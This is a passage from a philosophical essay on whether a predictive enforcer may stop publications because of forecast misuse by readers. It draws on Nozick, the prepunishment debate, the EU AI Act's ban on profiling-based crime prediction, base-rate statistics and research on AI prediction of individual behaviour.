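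Nozick expects the cost of compensation to discourage most preventive restraint. To compensate people for preventive detention, the public might have to build guarded resorts with hotels and recreational facilities, pleasant enough that other people would try to get in. Silencing a publisher costs much less. If a ban on the scientist's method protected 100 million people and cost her $1 million, each would owe one cent. The $1 million also leaves out the losses of patients who would have benefited from the method, because Nozick's principle compensates only the people whom the ban restrains. Compensation would therefore protect publishers less than it protects potential detainees.

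Payment does not make every restraint permissible either. Nozick condemns any scheme that fails to compensate people, but he applies this duty of compensation to restraints that are legitimate on other grounds. In a footnote he asks whether full compensation could justify detaining someone for a crime that depends on a future decision, and he leaves the question unanswered. Unless it could, paying the publisher $45,000 does not entitle the enforcer to stop the plans.

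### Using another person as a means

Other libertarians disagree about whether someone who encourages a wrongful act is responsible for it when another person freely chooses to commit it. Kinsella and Tinsley (2004), in *Causation and Aggression*, criticise the economists Murray Rothbard and Walter Block for holding that inciting a riot is not a crime. Rothbard called incitement a pure exercise of the right to speak. Block argues that rioters, unlike bullets, have free will, and adds that people often call for riots that never happen.

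But Block holds a person responsible for a crime if he uses threats or payment to get someone else to commit it. Kinsella and Tinsley call these exceptions ad hoc because a hired killer has free will too. If free will excuses the person who persuades a killer, it should also excuse the person who pays one. Mortellaro (2009), in *Causation and Responsibility*, agrees that Block is inconsistent but thinks that Rothbard's defence of incitement by words also applies to incitement by payment, because paying a killer does not give anyone control of his body.

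Kinsella and Tinsley instead ask whether someone intentionally used means calculated to invade another's body or property, and they count people among the possible means. A terrorist who posts a letter bomb uses both the innocent courier and the victim who opens the parcel. They also imagine a man who directs what he thinks is a remote-controlled tank to destroy his neighbour's house, while a person hidden inside watches which buttons he presses and drives the tank accordingly. The hidden driver is guilty, but that does not reduce the guilt of the man with the remote control.

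Block (2011), in *Rejoinder to Kinsella and Tinsley on Incitement, Causation, Aggression and Praxeology*, disputes parts of their paper. In a passage that Kinsella and Tinsley quote in their 2023 revision, he denies making exceptions. He says his rule protects people who stay at arm's length from a crime, not those who collude in it or aid it, though he admits that some cases are hard to place. A publisher who has no agreement with her readers seems to be at arm's length. An opponent could reply that knowingly helping a burglar is a form of aid, and Block's rule sets no limit on how much a person can know about a crime and still be at arm's length.

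Kinsella and Tinsley's test gives the publisher a better defence, because she contributes to the burglary without using the burglar as a means to it. The man with the remote control needs the hidden driver to destroy the house, whereas her effort to improve bank security would work just as well if the burglar never read the plans.

They also accept the foreseeability version of the intervening-agency doctrine, which is less favourable to the publisher because a forecast could then make her a cause of the burglary. The forecast alone would not make her an aggressor, because they require intent as well.

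The second difficulty is what counts as intent. Kinsella and Tinsley borrow an example from the philosopher Adolf Reinach, in which a man sends someone into a forest hoping that lightning will strike him. The man is punishable if he has calculated exactly where the lightning will strike and maliciously sends the victim there, but not if he merely hopes, even if the lightning does strike. They quote Reinach as saying that intention is present if the outcome is "expected with certainty". Taken literally, this would mean that a scientist who received an infallible forecast of an attack intended the attack.

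The example does not show that certainty without a wish for the outcome amounts to intent, because the man wants the victim dead in both versions. His calculation turns that wish into an effective plan. Reinach also describes intention as striving for an outcome, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, as when someone murders for an inheritance. The attack is not a means to the scientist's cures. If certainty were enough, a company that sold millions of kitchen knives would intend the stabbings that a few buyers were practically certain to commit.

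The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe offers a harder case, which Mortellaro discusses. An employer who knows there is a hidden trap on the way orders a worker to come to him, and the worker falls into it. Hoppe and Mortellaro both hold the employer responsible, although all he did was speak. His knowledge clearly matters. But unlike the burglar, who knows what he is doing, the worker does not know about the trap. Since nobody has to make a further decision to do wrong, Nozick's principle would not protect the employer either.

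### Objections to Nozick's treatment of risk

Rothbard thought that Nozick allowed too much restraint. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily, he argues that people may use force only against someone directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. He sees no stopping point if they may also use it against merely risky conduct. A government could, for example, ban alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes, and compensate the drinkers with free grape juice.

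Rothbard also argues that nobody can measure the risks of human action like the odds in a lottery or at roulette, where similar random events happen many times. An accurate enforcer would weaken this argument. If it estimated that each of a million readers had a 1% chance of committing a crime, and about 10,000 did, its probabilities would be hard to dismiss as subjective. But Rothbard says restraint would be wrong even if the risks were measurable, so better forecasts would not change his conclusion.

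Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, develops the objection by separating acts that begin an invasion of someone's rights from acts that merely make one more likely. An armed robber trying to enter a house has begun an invasion, while known robbers who meet for pizza have at most made one more likely. Warren opposes defining aggression by a threshold of probability. He also objects that Nozick blurs this distinction by letting a dominant agency forbid private punishment even when it does not know how risky the procedure is.

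This is a fair criticism of Nozick's argument for the state, but it weakens his principle about facilitating crime much less. The roulette wheel example also shows that probability alone does not decide the matter. The robbers' meal, like a country's build-up of arms, is harmless unless someone makes a further decision. Warren and Nozick would both have reason to protect the publisher of the alarm plans.

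Warren and Nozick disagree more sharply about compensation. Warren objects that Nozick allows an agency to restrict people without their consent and treats a fair offer of compensation as sufficient even if they refuse it. Warren also doubts that anyone can identify a fair price when the seller has not agreed to sell. A publisher who wants to expose bad security might refuse any sum, and on Warren's view the enforcer could not override her refusal by calculating that she was owed $45,000.

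Warren sees Nozick's later career as a sign of where such compromises lead. By 1989 Nozick had called his earlier libertarian position seriously inadequate and accepted some restrictions on freedom of speech. But his stated reason was that political institutions should express shared values, which has little to do with risk, so this is weak evidence that the principle of compensation led him to change his mind.

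Warren's own position leaves more room for doubt about the scientific method. He describes a view on which rights are absolute except in a few situations, such as an imminent catastrophe. He thinks it would be acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demanded it. The honest scientist is like the child because someone else would choose to do the killing. But delaying her paper is a much smaller imposition than torture, and her work would help the killer directly.

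Warren also admits that the idea of an aggressive act does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. Nozick's principle handles these cases more easily. If a scientist's experiment might release a deadly disease without any further wrong decision, the enforcer may prohibit it once the risk is high enough. But the enforcer may not stop her from publishing instructions that a stranger may later choose to misuse, even if the stranger's attack is more likely than the accidental release.

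## The pre-crime objection

The word "precrime" comes from Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", in which police arrest people for murders that three mutants foresee. People who object to a policy as "pre-crime" usually mean that it is unjust to act against somebody over a crime that has not happened. If they are right, the argument from prediction fails at its fifth step, which lets the enforcer stop a publication before anyone has done wrong.

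The pre-crime objection is usually raised on behalf of the person who is going to commit the crime. The publisher's case is different because the forecast is about someone else. Whether the objection applies to her depends on why it would be wrong to punish or restrain the future criminal.

### A ticket for tomorrow

Christopher New began the philosophical debate in 1992 with his paper "Time and Punishment". In his example, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells, a motorist, Algy, tells a policeman, Ben, that he will break the speed limit at 10:31 the next morning. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment Part One* (2012) adds that Algy knows the police cannot patrol that road at that time. Algy will pay if Ben fines him today, but will flee and never pay if Ben waits. Ben writes a ticket dated the next day, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes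 it. The next morning Algy speeds, as he said he would.

New sees nothing wrong with punishing Algy in advance, because Algy really does commit the offence and receives the punishment he deserves. New accepts that guilt and punishment must be connected, but he doubts that it matters which comes first, since a customer may pay for goods before or after receiving them. He suggests that only ignorance of the future prevents us from practising prepunishment, the punishment of a person for a crime not yet committed. An enforcer with accurate forecasts would not have that limitation.

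Algy's consent makes the example easier to accept than most real cases would be, and a fine paid in advance looks rather like a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* therefore considers a version in which Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for a night, and Algy speeds after his release. Kaiserman still concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment in principle, although he thinks the conditions that would justify it will hardly ever arise.

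Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that Algy is still innocent when Ben punishes him. Until 10:31 Algy has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he can decide not to speed, and Smilansky argues that respect for him as a moral agent requires Ben to leave it open. New answered that if Ben knows Algy will not change his mind, waiting is an "empty gesture". Kaiserman supports New by comparing Algy to a man who sped last week and owns a time machine. The man could go back and burn his car before the offence, but he won't. Nobody thinks the police must let him off because he still has that opportunity.

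The comparison shows that an opportunity nobody will take does not make punishment unjust. It is less persuasive when applied to a reader who would stay at home if the enforcer warned him, because a warning could keep him innocent and punishing him would waste that chance.

New's argument also doesn't cover punishment that prevents the crime. Algy speeds whether or not Ben fines him, but an enforcer that jails a reader to stop a robbery would be punishing him for a robbery that never takes place. *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (Greene, 2022) points out that New allowed that retributivists, who think punishment must be deserved, could reasonably reject prepunishment of that kind.

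### Can a compatibilist object?

Smilansky returned to the subject with *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), which argues that compatibilists have no principled way to rule prepunishment out. He asks us to assume that earlier events determine everything people do, and that we can know in advance who will commit a crime. On the compatibilist view, a man whose robbery is already determined will still be responsible for it, and since we know he will not change his mind, we have no reason to wait until after the robbery to punish him. Most people find prepunishment abhorrent, so Smilansky concludes that compatibilism is far more radical than it appears.

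Smilansky's argument is awkward for anyone who defends the publisher on compatibilist grounds. If he is right, the same freedom of the reader that protects the publisher also makes the reader a proper target for punishment before he commits a crime.

Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from predictability, not determinism. Suppose that choices are undetermined but the police have a time machine. They could travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime, and come back to punish him before he commits it. He could still stop at the last moment, but they know that he won't. People who believe in undetermined free will therefore face the same temptation to punish early as compatibilists do.

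Beebee also doubts that common sense condemns prepunishment. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes any preparation for an intended act of terrorism an offence. She thinks many people support such laws because they stop attacks, not because they punish intentions. Smilansky answered that the law punishes conspirators for conspiring, usually with a different sentence from the one for the completed crime.

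Greene thinks the law of attempts is a better example. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law, allows a court to convict a man of attempted murder if he intends to kill and has taken a "substantial step" towards it, such as lying in wait. It generally recommends treating the attempt as seriously as the completed offence. A man who voluntarily gives up his plan has a defence, even if he had already taken the step. One explanation of these rules is that the court punishes a convicted man for what he would have done, and treats his intention and preparations as evidence of it. If so, prepunishment is already part of American law. Another explanation is that the court punishes him for taking the step with that intention. Greene argues only that the first explanation fits some convictions best.

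The law of criminal attempt requires a present intention and a substantial step. A reader who intends to kill and has bought the equipment may meet both conditions, but a contented graduate student who will turn violent only after losing his job meets neither.

Stephen Kearns was more dismissive in 2008, calling prepunishment "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody" (quoted in Smilansky 2008, *Prepunishment for compatibilists*). According to Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, one of Kearns's reasons was that prepunishment might cause the crime, because a person jailed while innocent may come out angry enough to commit it. Smilansky replied that he meant only cases in which the person already fully intends the crime and will commit it whether or not anyone punishes him first. That answers Kearns, but it makes the argument almost useless to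 the enforcer, who has authority only to prevent crimes, because punishing the reader would not prevent a crime that will happen either way.

Michael Robinson offers compatibilists a simpler answer in *A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment* (2010). A person deserves punishment for a crime only if he has committed it, and the future robber hasn't, even if determinism makes his robbery certain. Kaiserman objects that this assumes what Robinson needs to prove, because the dispute is about whether people can deserve things only for what they have already done. He gives the example of a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve praise before setting out. If the soldier backs out at the last minute, many people would say that he never deserved the praise, which suggests that it was for the mission and not for volunteering.

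Yaffe (2011) argues for Robinson's conclusion in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*. Everybody agrees that a court may punish people only for actual crimes, not for crimes they would have committed in other circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether future events are already actual. Determinism does not settle the question, because an event can be certain to happen without yet being actual. Someone who punishes in advance therefore risks punishing a crime that does not exist. Yaffe adds that a punishment is just only if the person punished is in a position to see it as just, which requires him to accept the act as his own. He may dread what he will do tomorrow, but Yaffe thinks he cannot yet feel guilty about it.

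Kaiserman disagrees about the psychology. He imagines a habitual speeder who realizes in jail that speeding is wrong, knows he is weak enough to do it again, and sincerely regrets it. The disagreement is hard to resolve, but it gives compatibilists a reason for waiting that does not depend on whether the choice is determined, which Smilansky said they lacked.

### Punishing and preventing

Locking someone up to prevent a crime is different from punishing him for it. Kaiserman points out that if the detention works, there is no crime to punish. Yaffe shows that averting the crime makes the detention better as a preventive measure, since that was its purpose, but worse as a punishment, because the detainee never becomes guilty of anything.

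The enforcer might still try to justify prepunishment as a way to deter other people, an argument Kaiserman works through. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 people who would commit a certain crime, the police could punish 60 afterwards, 20 only beforehand, and 20 never. If the police punish only afterwards, someone considering the crime should expect a 60% chance of punishment. If they also punish the second group beforehand, the chance rises to 80%. But someone who is about to commit the crime and hasn't yet been punished can rule out being in the second group, so his chance is 60 out of the remaining 80, or 75%.

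But the police could produce the same 75% by publicly promising to send a letter to everyone in the second group. Anyone who had not received one could make the same calculation, and nobody would go to jail before offending. Kaiserman therefore thinks deterrence could justify prepunishment only through its effect at an earlier stage, when the higher figure of 80% might discourage people from keeping criminal company or holding grudges. That is a weak basis for jailing people who have done nothing, and an enforcer that can forecast crimes has more direct ways to prevent them.

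If the enforcer says it is preventing rather than punishing, it no longer needs to show that the reader deserves to be restrained, but it must still justify restraining him. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, finds it odd that people may not stop an attack they know is coming merely because the attacker has not got far enough with it. Yaffe gives a reason for waiting, even when the attack is certain. People who hurt an attacker often defend themselves partly by saying that he got what he would have deserved. He does not strictly deserve it, because they stopped him, but the defence is stronger the closer he came to carrying out the attack.

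On this view, the enforcer should let the burglar approach the bank before stopping him, if it can do so safely. Yaffe accepts that other considerations can outweigh the reason for waiting. For example, he would not convict a woman of murder for killing an abusive partner in his sleep to stop him from killing her when he woke. He also admits that he relies on introspection for part of his argument, the claim that people feel something closer to guilt about a wrong they are about to commit than about a distant one.

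Yaffe's reason for waiting does not apply to an honest publisher. She will never commit the bank burglary herself, so restraining her on the night it happens comes no closer to giving her what she deserves than restraining her a year earlier.

### What a dangerous person must already have done

In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan (2011) argues that the law has no good way to deal with a responsible person who is dangerous but has not yet committed a crime. The state can punish responsible people for crimes they have committed, and it can confine people who are dangerous because of mental illness. Legislators have filled the gap between these powers by making early preparations criminal, though Ferzan thinks such conduct deserves little punishment or none. She proposes to borrow from the theory of self-defence instead. Just as an attacker's own conduct gives his victim the right to respond,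 a person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state the right to stop him.

In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) holds that to be liable to deadly defence, an attacker must have formed an intention, without justification or excuse, to kill the defender or to act in a way that recklessly risks killing him, and the defender must have no other way to survive. An attacker who merely pretends is also liable if he knows that the defender may believe him. Force against a liable attacker does not wrong him. On both accounts, a person can be liable only because of something he has already done or decided, so a forecast of what he will do is not enough.

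Alexander, in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, considers people who have not yet reached that point. A man has often said that he will kill anyone who sleeps with his wife. He is about to walk into his office, where he keeps a gun and where his wife has left a voicemail confessing to an affair. Her lover, who is in a wheelchair, can best defend himself before the man hears the message. At that moment the man intends no harm. Alexander suggests that if the man is not yet culpable, the lover should treat him like an innocent person who is about to become dangerous.

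Force against an innocent person has to be justified differently, as the lesser evil. In another of Alexander's examples, a brainwashed soldier is walking to his shift at a missile silo. He expects a boring day, but he will soon receive an order to launch a nuclear missile and will obey it. Alexander thinks a special forces team would be justified in shooting him on the way if it could not stop him later. If the soldier were going to kill only one person, Alexander thinks neither the victim nor a rescuer would be justified in using force against him, though the victim might be excused.

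Other theorists set stricter conditions on long-term detention. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, Walen (2011) defends long-term preventive detention for people whom a court has already convicted. Walen argues that by committing crimes, these people lose a status that protects other citizens, and treats this loss as part of their punishment, so proportionality can limit it. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner begin with a right to be presumed harmless. They argue that a person can lose this right by committing a serious violent offence, but even then they would allow detention only if he is dangerous and no milder measure would be enough.

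These theories give similar answers about the enforcer's readers. On Ferzan's view, a terrorist who has resolved to kill and is collecting materials has begun conduct that makes him liable, though Walen, Ashworth and Zedner would want a conviction before a long detention. The contented student is like the man outside his office, but is years rather than seconds away from the message. None of these theorists would let the state lock the student up because of the forecast, unless his attack would be catastrophic and nothing milder could stop it.

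Detention is an extreme measure, however, and people accept milder restraints on those who have done nothing wrong. Alexander counts gun control laws among preventive measures, and they apply to everybody. The enforcer could guard the student's workplace or help him find another job. Keeping one paper from him would harm him far less than prison would, but the enforcer would still be treating him as a suspect for something he has not thought of doing.

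### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

European law already restricts judging people by what they are like rather than by what they have done. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble connects the ban with the presumption of innocence.

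The same article allows systems that support a human assessment of whether a person is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Police may therefore use AI to analyse a suspect's purchases of explosives. According to the preamble, the ban also does not cover tools that examine suspicious transactions for fraud by companies, or that help customs officers find drugs along known trafficking routes.

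Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover systems that combine a profile with other evidence, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Still, the ban has no exception for accurate systems. If the enforcer predicted the student's attack only from his temperament and debts, the ban would apply even if its forecasts had never been wrong. A prediction about the terrorist could be lawful because he has already bought materials, but the exception covers only systems that support a human assessor, so it would not cover a machine that decides alone.

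The article does not directly help a publisher. An aggregate forecast does not assess any particular person, and the article regulates predictions, not what an authority does to third parties because of them.

### The publisher's version

The objection protects the reader because he has not yet done anything wrong. The publisher can argue that it protects her at least as well:

1. The enforcer may not restrain a person for a crime that he will commit but has neither begun nor planned, because he is still innocent of it.
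2. A person who will never commit the crime has at least as strong a claim against restraint.
3. The publisher has neither begun nor planned her reader's crime, and she will never commit it.
4. So the enforcer may not restrain the publisher for her reader's crime.

Alexander's soldier shows that the first premise needs an exception for catastrophes. Someone who agrees with New will reject that premise more generally, but even the defenders of prepunishment give the enforcer no grounds for acting against the publisher. Kaiserman imagines that A is about to punch V, who can protect himself only by using B as a shield. V also knows that B, who works for the mafia, will be ordered to punch him tomorrow and will do it. Kaiserman thinks V may use B as a shield now, because B will owe him that kind of protection after tomorrow's assault. He compares this with contract law, which in many places lets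 a customer sue as soon as it is clear that a supplier will not deliver. The publisher will never owe anything of this kind for the burglary, because someone else will commit it.

The third premise is a better target for a supporter of restraint. Alexander counts a person as a culpable aggressor if she intends to help another culpable aggressor and her help would be unjustifiable if the facts were as she believes. He and Ferzan would not punish her before she acted, but they think her intention can make her liable to preventive force before then. If the scientist has read the forecast, and her reasons for publishing do not justify the risk, then publishing the paper is her own wrong, which she already plans to commit, and the paper may already be at the printer.

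The pre-crime objection applies only to innocent publishers. It shows that the enforcer may not treat an innocent publisher as if she had committed her reader's crime. A publisher who knows the forecast might not be innocent, but even if publishing with that knowledge is wrong, the enforcer would still have to show that it is a form of force or fraud.

### An order without blame

Supporters of restraint can also say that the objection confuses an order with a punishment. An injunction, which is a court order to do something or refrain from it, would bar the publisher from releasing the alarm plans, but it would not accuse her of burglary. Similarly, when police close a road because a building is about to collapse, the drivers they turn back do not think they are being blamed.

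An injunction against publishing need not punish anybody, so much of the debate that New began does not apply to it. Robinson's principle about desert, Smilansky's complaint about punishing the innocent and Yaffe's demand that the offender be able to own his act all concern punishment. If the publisher disobeys the injunction, a court can punish her for disobeying, which she has actually done. But that penalty would be just only if the enforcer had the right to give the order, so the threat of it cannot help to establish that right.

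But once the enforcer stops blaming the publisher, it loses the usual justification for singling someone out. Ferzan's dangerous person has begun a crime, and Walen's detainee has been convicted of one. Even the contented student, if the forecast is right, would have attacked his colleagues. The publisher bears the burden of restraint even though the predicted wrongdoer is someone else.

The road closure applies to every driver, usually for a short time, and keeps them out of danger too. An injunction against publishing the alarm plans restricts one person for the safety of others, and it lasts as long as the plans are useful to burglars. Nozick's duty of compensation could make the injunction less unfair, but it would not show that the enforcer was entitled to impose it.

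A publisher who is not to blame is much like an innocent bystander. Alexander allows others to put a bystander at risk only when that is the lesser evil. An enforcer bound by side constraints cannot use this justification for restraining a publisher when the predicted misuse is an ordinary crime.

The scientist's case is harder because Nozick left open whether side constraints give way when the alternative is catastrophic. Alexander observes that the team that shoots the soldier does not use him as a means, and the same is true of an enforcer that stops the scientist. The official who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs that man for his plan, whereas the enforcer's aim would be met just as well if the scientist had never written her paper. Someone who accepts that the team may shoot the soldier can therefore hardly say that innocence always rules out restraint. The scientist is further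 from the harm than the soldier, who would launch the missile himself, but the enforcer would only tell her to withhold a paper, while the team would kill the soldier.

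## What the forecast must get right

Supporters of restraint who rely on the enforcer's forecast have to explain what they mean by calling it accurate. "99.9% accurate" could mean that the enforcer is right about 99.9% of all readers, that it identifies 99.9% of misusers, or that 99.9% of the readers it accuses are misusers. When misusers are rare, one of these figures can be close to 100% while another is close to zero.

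### Ten misusers in a million readers

Suppose the scientist's paper has 1,000,000 readers, and 10 of them will misuse it. A predictor that correctly classifies 99.9% of misusers and 99.9% of other readers will probably flag all 10 misusers, but it will also flag about 1,000 other people. An enforcer that arrested everyone flagged would arrest about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

If the predictor wrongly flags only one innocent reader in a million, its list contains about ten misusers and one innocent reader, so about 91% of the people on it are misusers. The improvement comes entirely from fewer false alarms, because the predictor is no better than before at finding misusers.

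Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Only 10 of the million readers are misusers, so a predictor that clears everybody is 99.999% accurate even though it never finds a misuser.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that a flagged reader is a misuser = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A predictor's likelihood ratio is the share of misusers it flags divided by the share of innocent readers it flags. Before any flag, the odds that a given reader is a misuser are about 1 to 100,000. The first predictor has a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.001, or 999, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 100. The second has a ratio of 999,000, so a flag raises them to about 10 to 1. A flagged reader is more likely than not to be a misuser only if the ratio is above about 100,000.

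A predictor can look much better in a test than it will be in use. If someone tests the first predictor on 1,000 known misusers and 1,000 innocent people, it will flag about 999 misusers and one innocent person, so 99.9% of its accusations will be correct, compared with only 1% among real readers. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of this design in suicide and self-harm research, which also tries to predict rare acts by individuals.

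Spittal and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies of algorithms that predict self-harm and suicide. The algorithms correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves, and flagged 45% to 82% of those who did. The researchers then applied a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the algorithms' average, to different groups. Among patients already treated in hospital for self-harm, about two thirds of those flagged would harm themselves again within a year. In the general population, only about one flagged person in a thousand would die by suicide in that time.

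One American study in the review had a likelihood ratio of about 850, close to that of the first predictor above, but only 14% of its flags were correct. The enforcer would need a ratio over 100 times as high for most of its accusations against individual readers to be correct.

### How well AI predicts individuals

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from the laboratory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared the two. The average scores imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised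 models gave it about 57%.

Centaur learned mainly how people in general behave in a given task. The enforcer would have to infer from a particular reader's other behaviour that he will rob a bank, even if he has never robbed anyone. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless version of this problem by giving 591 people several different tasks and using each person's behaviour in one to predict that person's behaviour in another. Its model did slightly better than Centaur. The typical probability it gave to the choice the person actually made was about 46%, compared with Centaur's 44%, when it used behaviour in a different kind of task to predict how people would play a game of learning which options pay best.

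Other researchers have built "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), models given transcripts of interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested twins on new questions in 19 studies. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.20.

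Most of the twins' accuracy therefore came from predicting how people usually answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that models can predict personality scores with low average error while staying close to the population average. This kind of accuracy does not help find misusers, because the average reader harms nobody.

Predicting what happens to people over several years has been harder still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, hundreds of researchers used detailed surveys to predict six outcomes for teenagers and their families. The best entries only modestly outperformed a simple model with four variables. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the exercise to 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160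 models for each. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model that used a single fact was 0.01.

The Fragile Families results do not show that lives are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that larger datasets with more informative variables might make some outcomes more predictable. Cantrell and colleagues also used standard methods and left newer ones for later work. *LifeSentence* (2026) used one of those newer methods and found that language models can make competitive predictions from fairly small surveys because they have already learned so much about work, education and health. It still recommends better estimates of uncertainty before anyone applies such models to individuals.

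Better data do not solve the whole problem, however. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model using government records on the whole population found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. The best model using a much smaller survey found 66%, and 91% of its picks were right. A language model and another system designed for life histories did no better than older methods, but the teams built these models in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

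Sivak and colleagues then simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. They estimated that even a model with perfect knowledge of everyone's age, partner and intentions would miss between 1% and 17% of the people in the survey who had a child. An enforcer would know far more about a reader than a survey records, but chance may also help lead that reader to crime. To forecast that the contented graduate student will attack his colleagues, the enforcer must foresee that he will lose his job, which may depend on decisions his employer has not yet made.

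The survey did better largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children. On a combined score from 0 to 1, a model that used only these stated intentions scored 0.64, and the best survey model scored 0.76. A man planning a murder would not admit it in a survey, but an enforcer might discover his plan in other ways. If intentions matter as much in predicting misuse, the enforcer's best forecasts will be about readers who have already decided to do harm. It can stop those readers once they begin to act, instead of stopping the publisher.

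### Predicting a crowd

An aggregate forecast is much easier to make, especially for a work with many readers. If each of a million readers independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or more than 99.99%.

The calculation assumes that readers decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a violent movement appears and 20 of its members misuse the paper, and that otherwise nobody does. Each reader's average risk is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of misusers is still ten, but the chance of any misuse is only 50%. Even so, for most ordinary crimes and widely read works, an insurer with good crime statistics could predict misuse with near certainty.

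To strengthen the case for restraint, a superintelligence would have to add information missing from the statistics, such as who will misuse a publication, when they will do it or how much harm they will cause.

A forecast that names the misusers helps the enforcer deal with them directly, which reduces the need to restrain anyone else. Timing affects whether a defence will be ready. A bank that will replace its alarms next year has little to fear from a burglar who reads how the current ones work now but won't act for ten years. Severity matters most for deciding whether to allow publication, because ten readers who each steal $500 and one reader who kills thousands call for very different responses. A forecast that only counted misusers would make the thieves look ten times as serious as the killer.

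### The difference publication makes

The forecast must include what would happen without the publication, as well as who would misuse it, when, and how much harm they would do. A burglar who uses published alarm plans might have bribed a guard if he hadn't had them. In that case, blocking publication would not prevent the burglary, even though the burglary is a misuse of the plans.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) provide a framework for estimating this difference. They wrote it for AI researchers deciding what to publish, but they also apply it to other fields. They ask whether an attacker would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from other attackers, and whether he can understand the publication and has the resources to use it.

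Publishing a scientist's method makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use the method but could not have discovered it. A government laboratory may be able to invent the method itself, while an untrained amateur could not follow it. The form of publication also matters, since a general insight mainly helps experts and a ready-made tool helps people with less skill. An enforcer that assumed publication made a difference to every hostile reader would overestimate the harm.

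Defenders also read what is published, and how much they gain depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily it can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe think revealing a software flaw often improves security, because a company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Research on making dangerous biological viruses is different, because nobody has found a vaccine for some of them. Publishing plans for a uranium centrifuge does not help people build better shelters against nuclear bombs.

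Physical locks fall somewhere in the middle. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, partly because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems around the world by hand. The alarm plans are similar, but only the banks that appear in them need new equipment.

Suppose the enforcer correctly names ten readers who will use the alarm plans to break into banks before the banks can react. Six of them would have broken in without the plans. Publication also embarrasses the banks into improving their alarms, which stops seven later burglaries by people who never saw the plans. There are then ten burglaries if the plans are published and thirteen if the enforcer blocks them, even though it was right about every reader it named.

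Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and reject the common argument among scientists that one group's restraint is pointless because another will soon publish the same thing. The enforcer is well placed to use this question because it could stop the other group too. Stopping every group prevents more harm than stopping one, but it also loses more benefit, because patients never get the method instead of waiting a few months for it.

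### Harm avoided and benefits lost

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits that have nothing to do with security, such as economic growth and better health, and say that these may outweigh a net increase in misuse. A fuller rule for someone who is willing to make the comparison is to stop a publication only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *B*

Here *p*₁ is the chance of an attack with publication, *p*₀ is the chance without it, *H* is the harm an attack would do, and *B* is everything lost by stopping publication, including the burden on the publisher. If publication helps defenders more than attackers, *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀ and the rule never favours restraint. If several kinds of attack are possible, the left-hand side is the sum of the terms for each kind.

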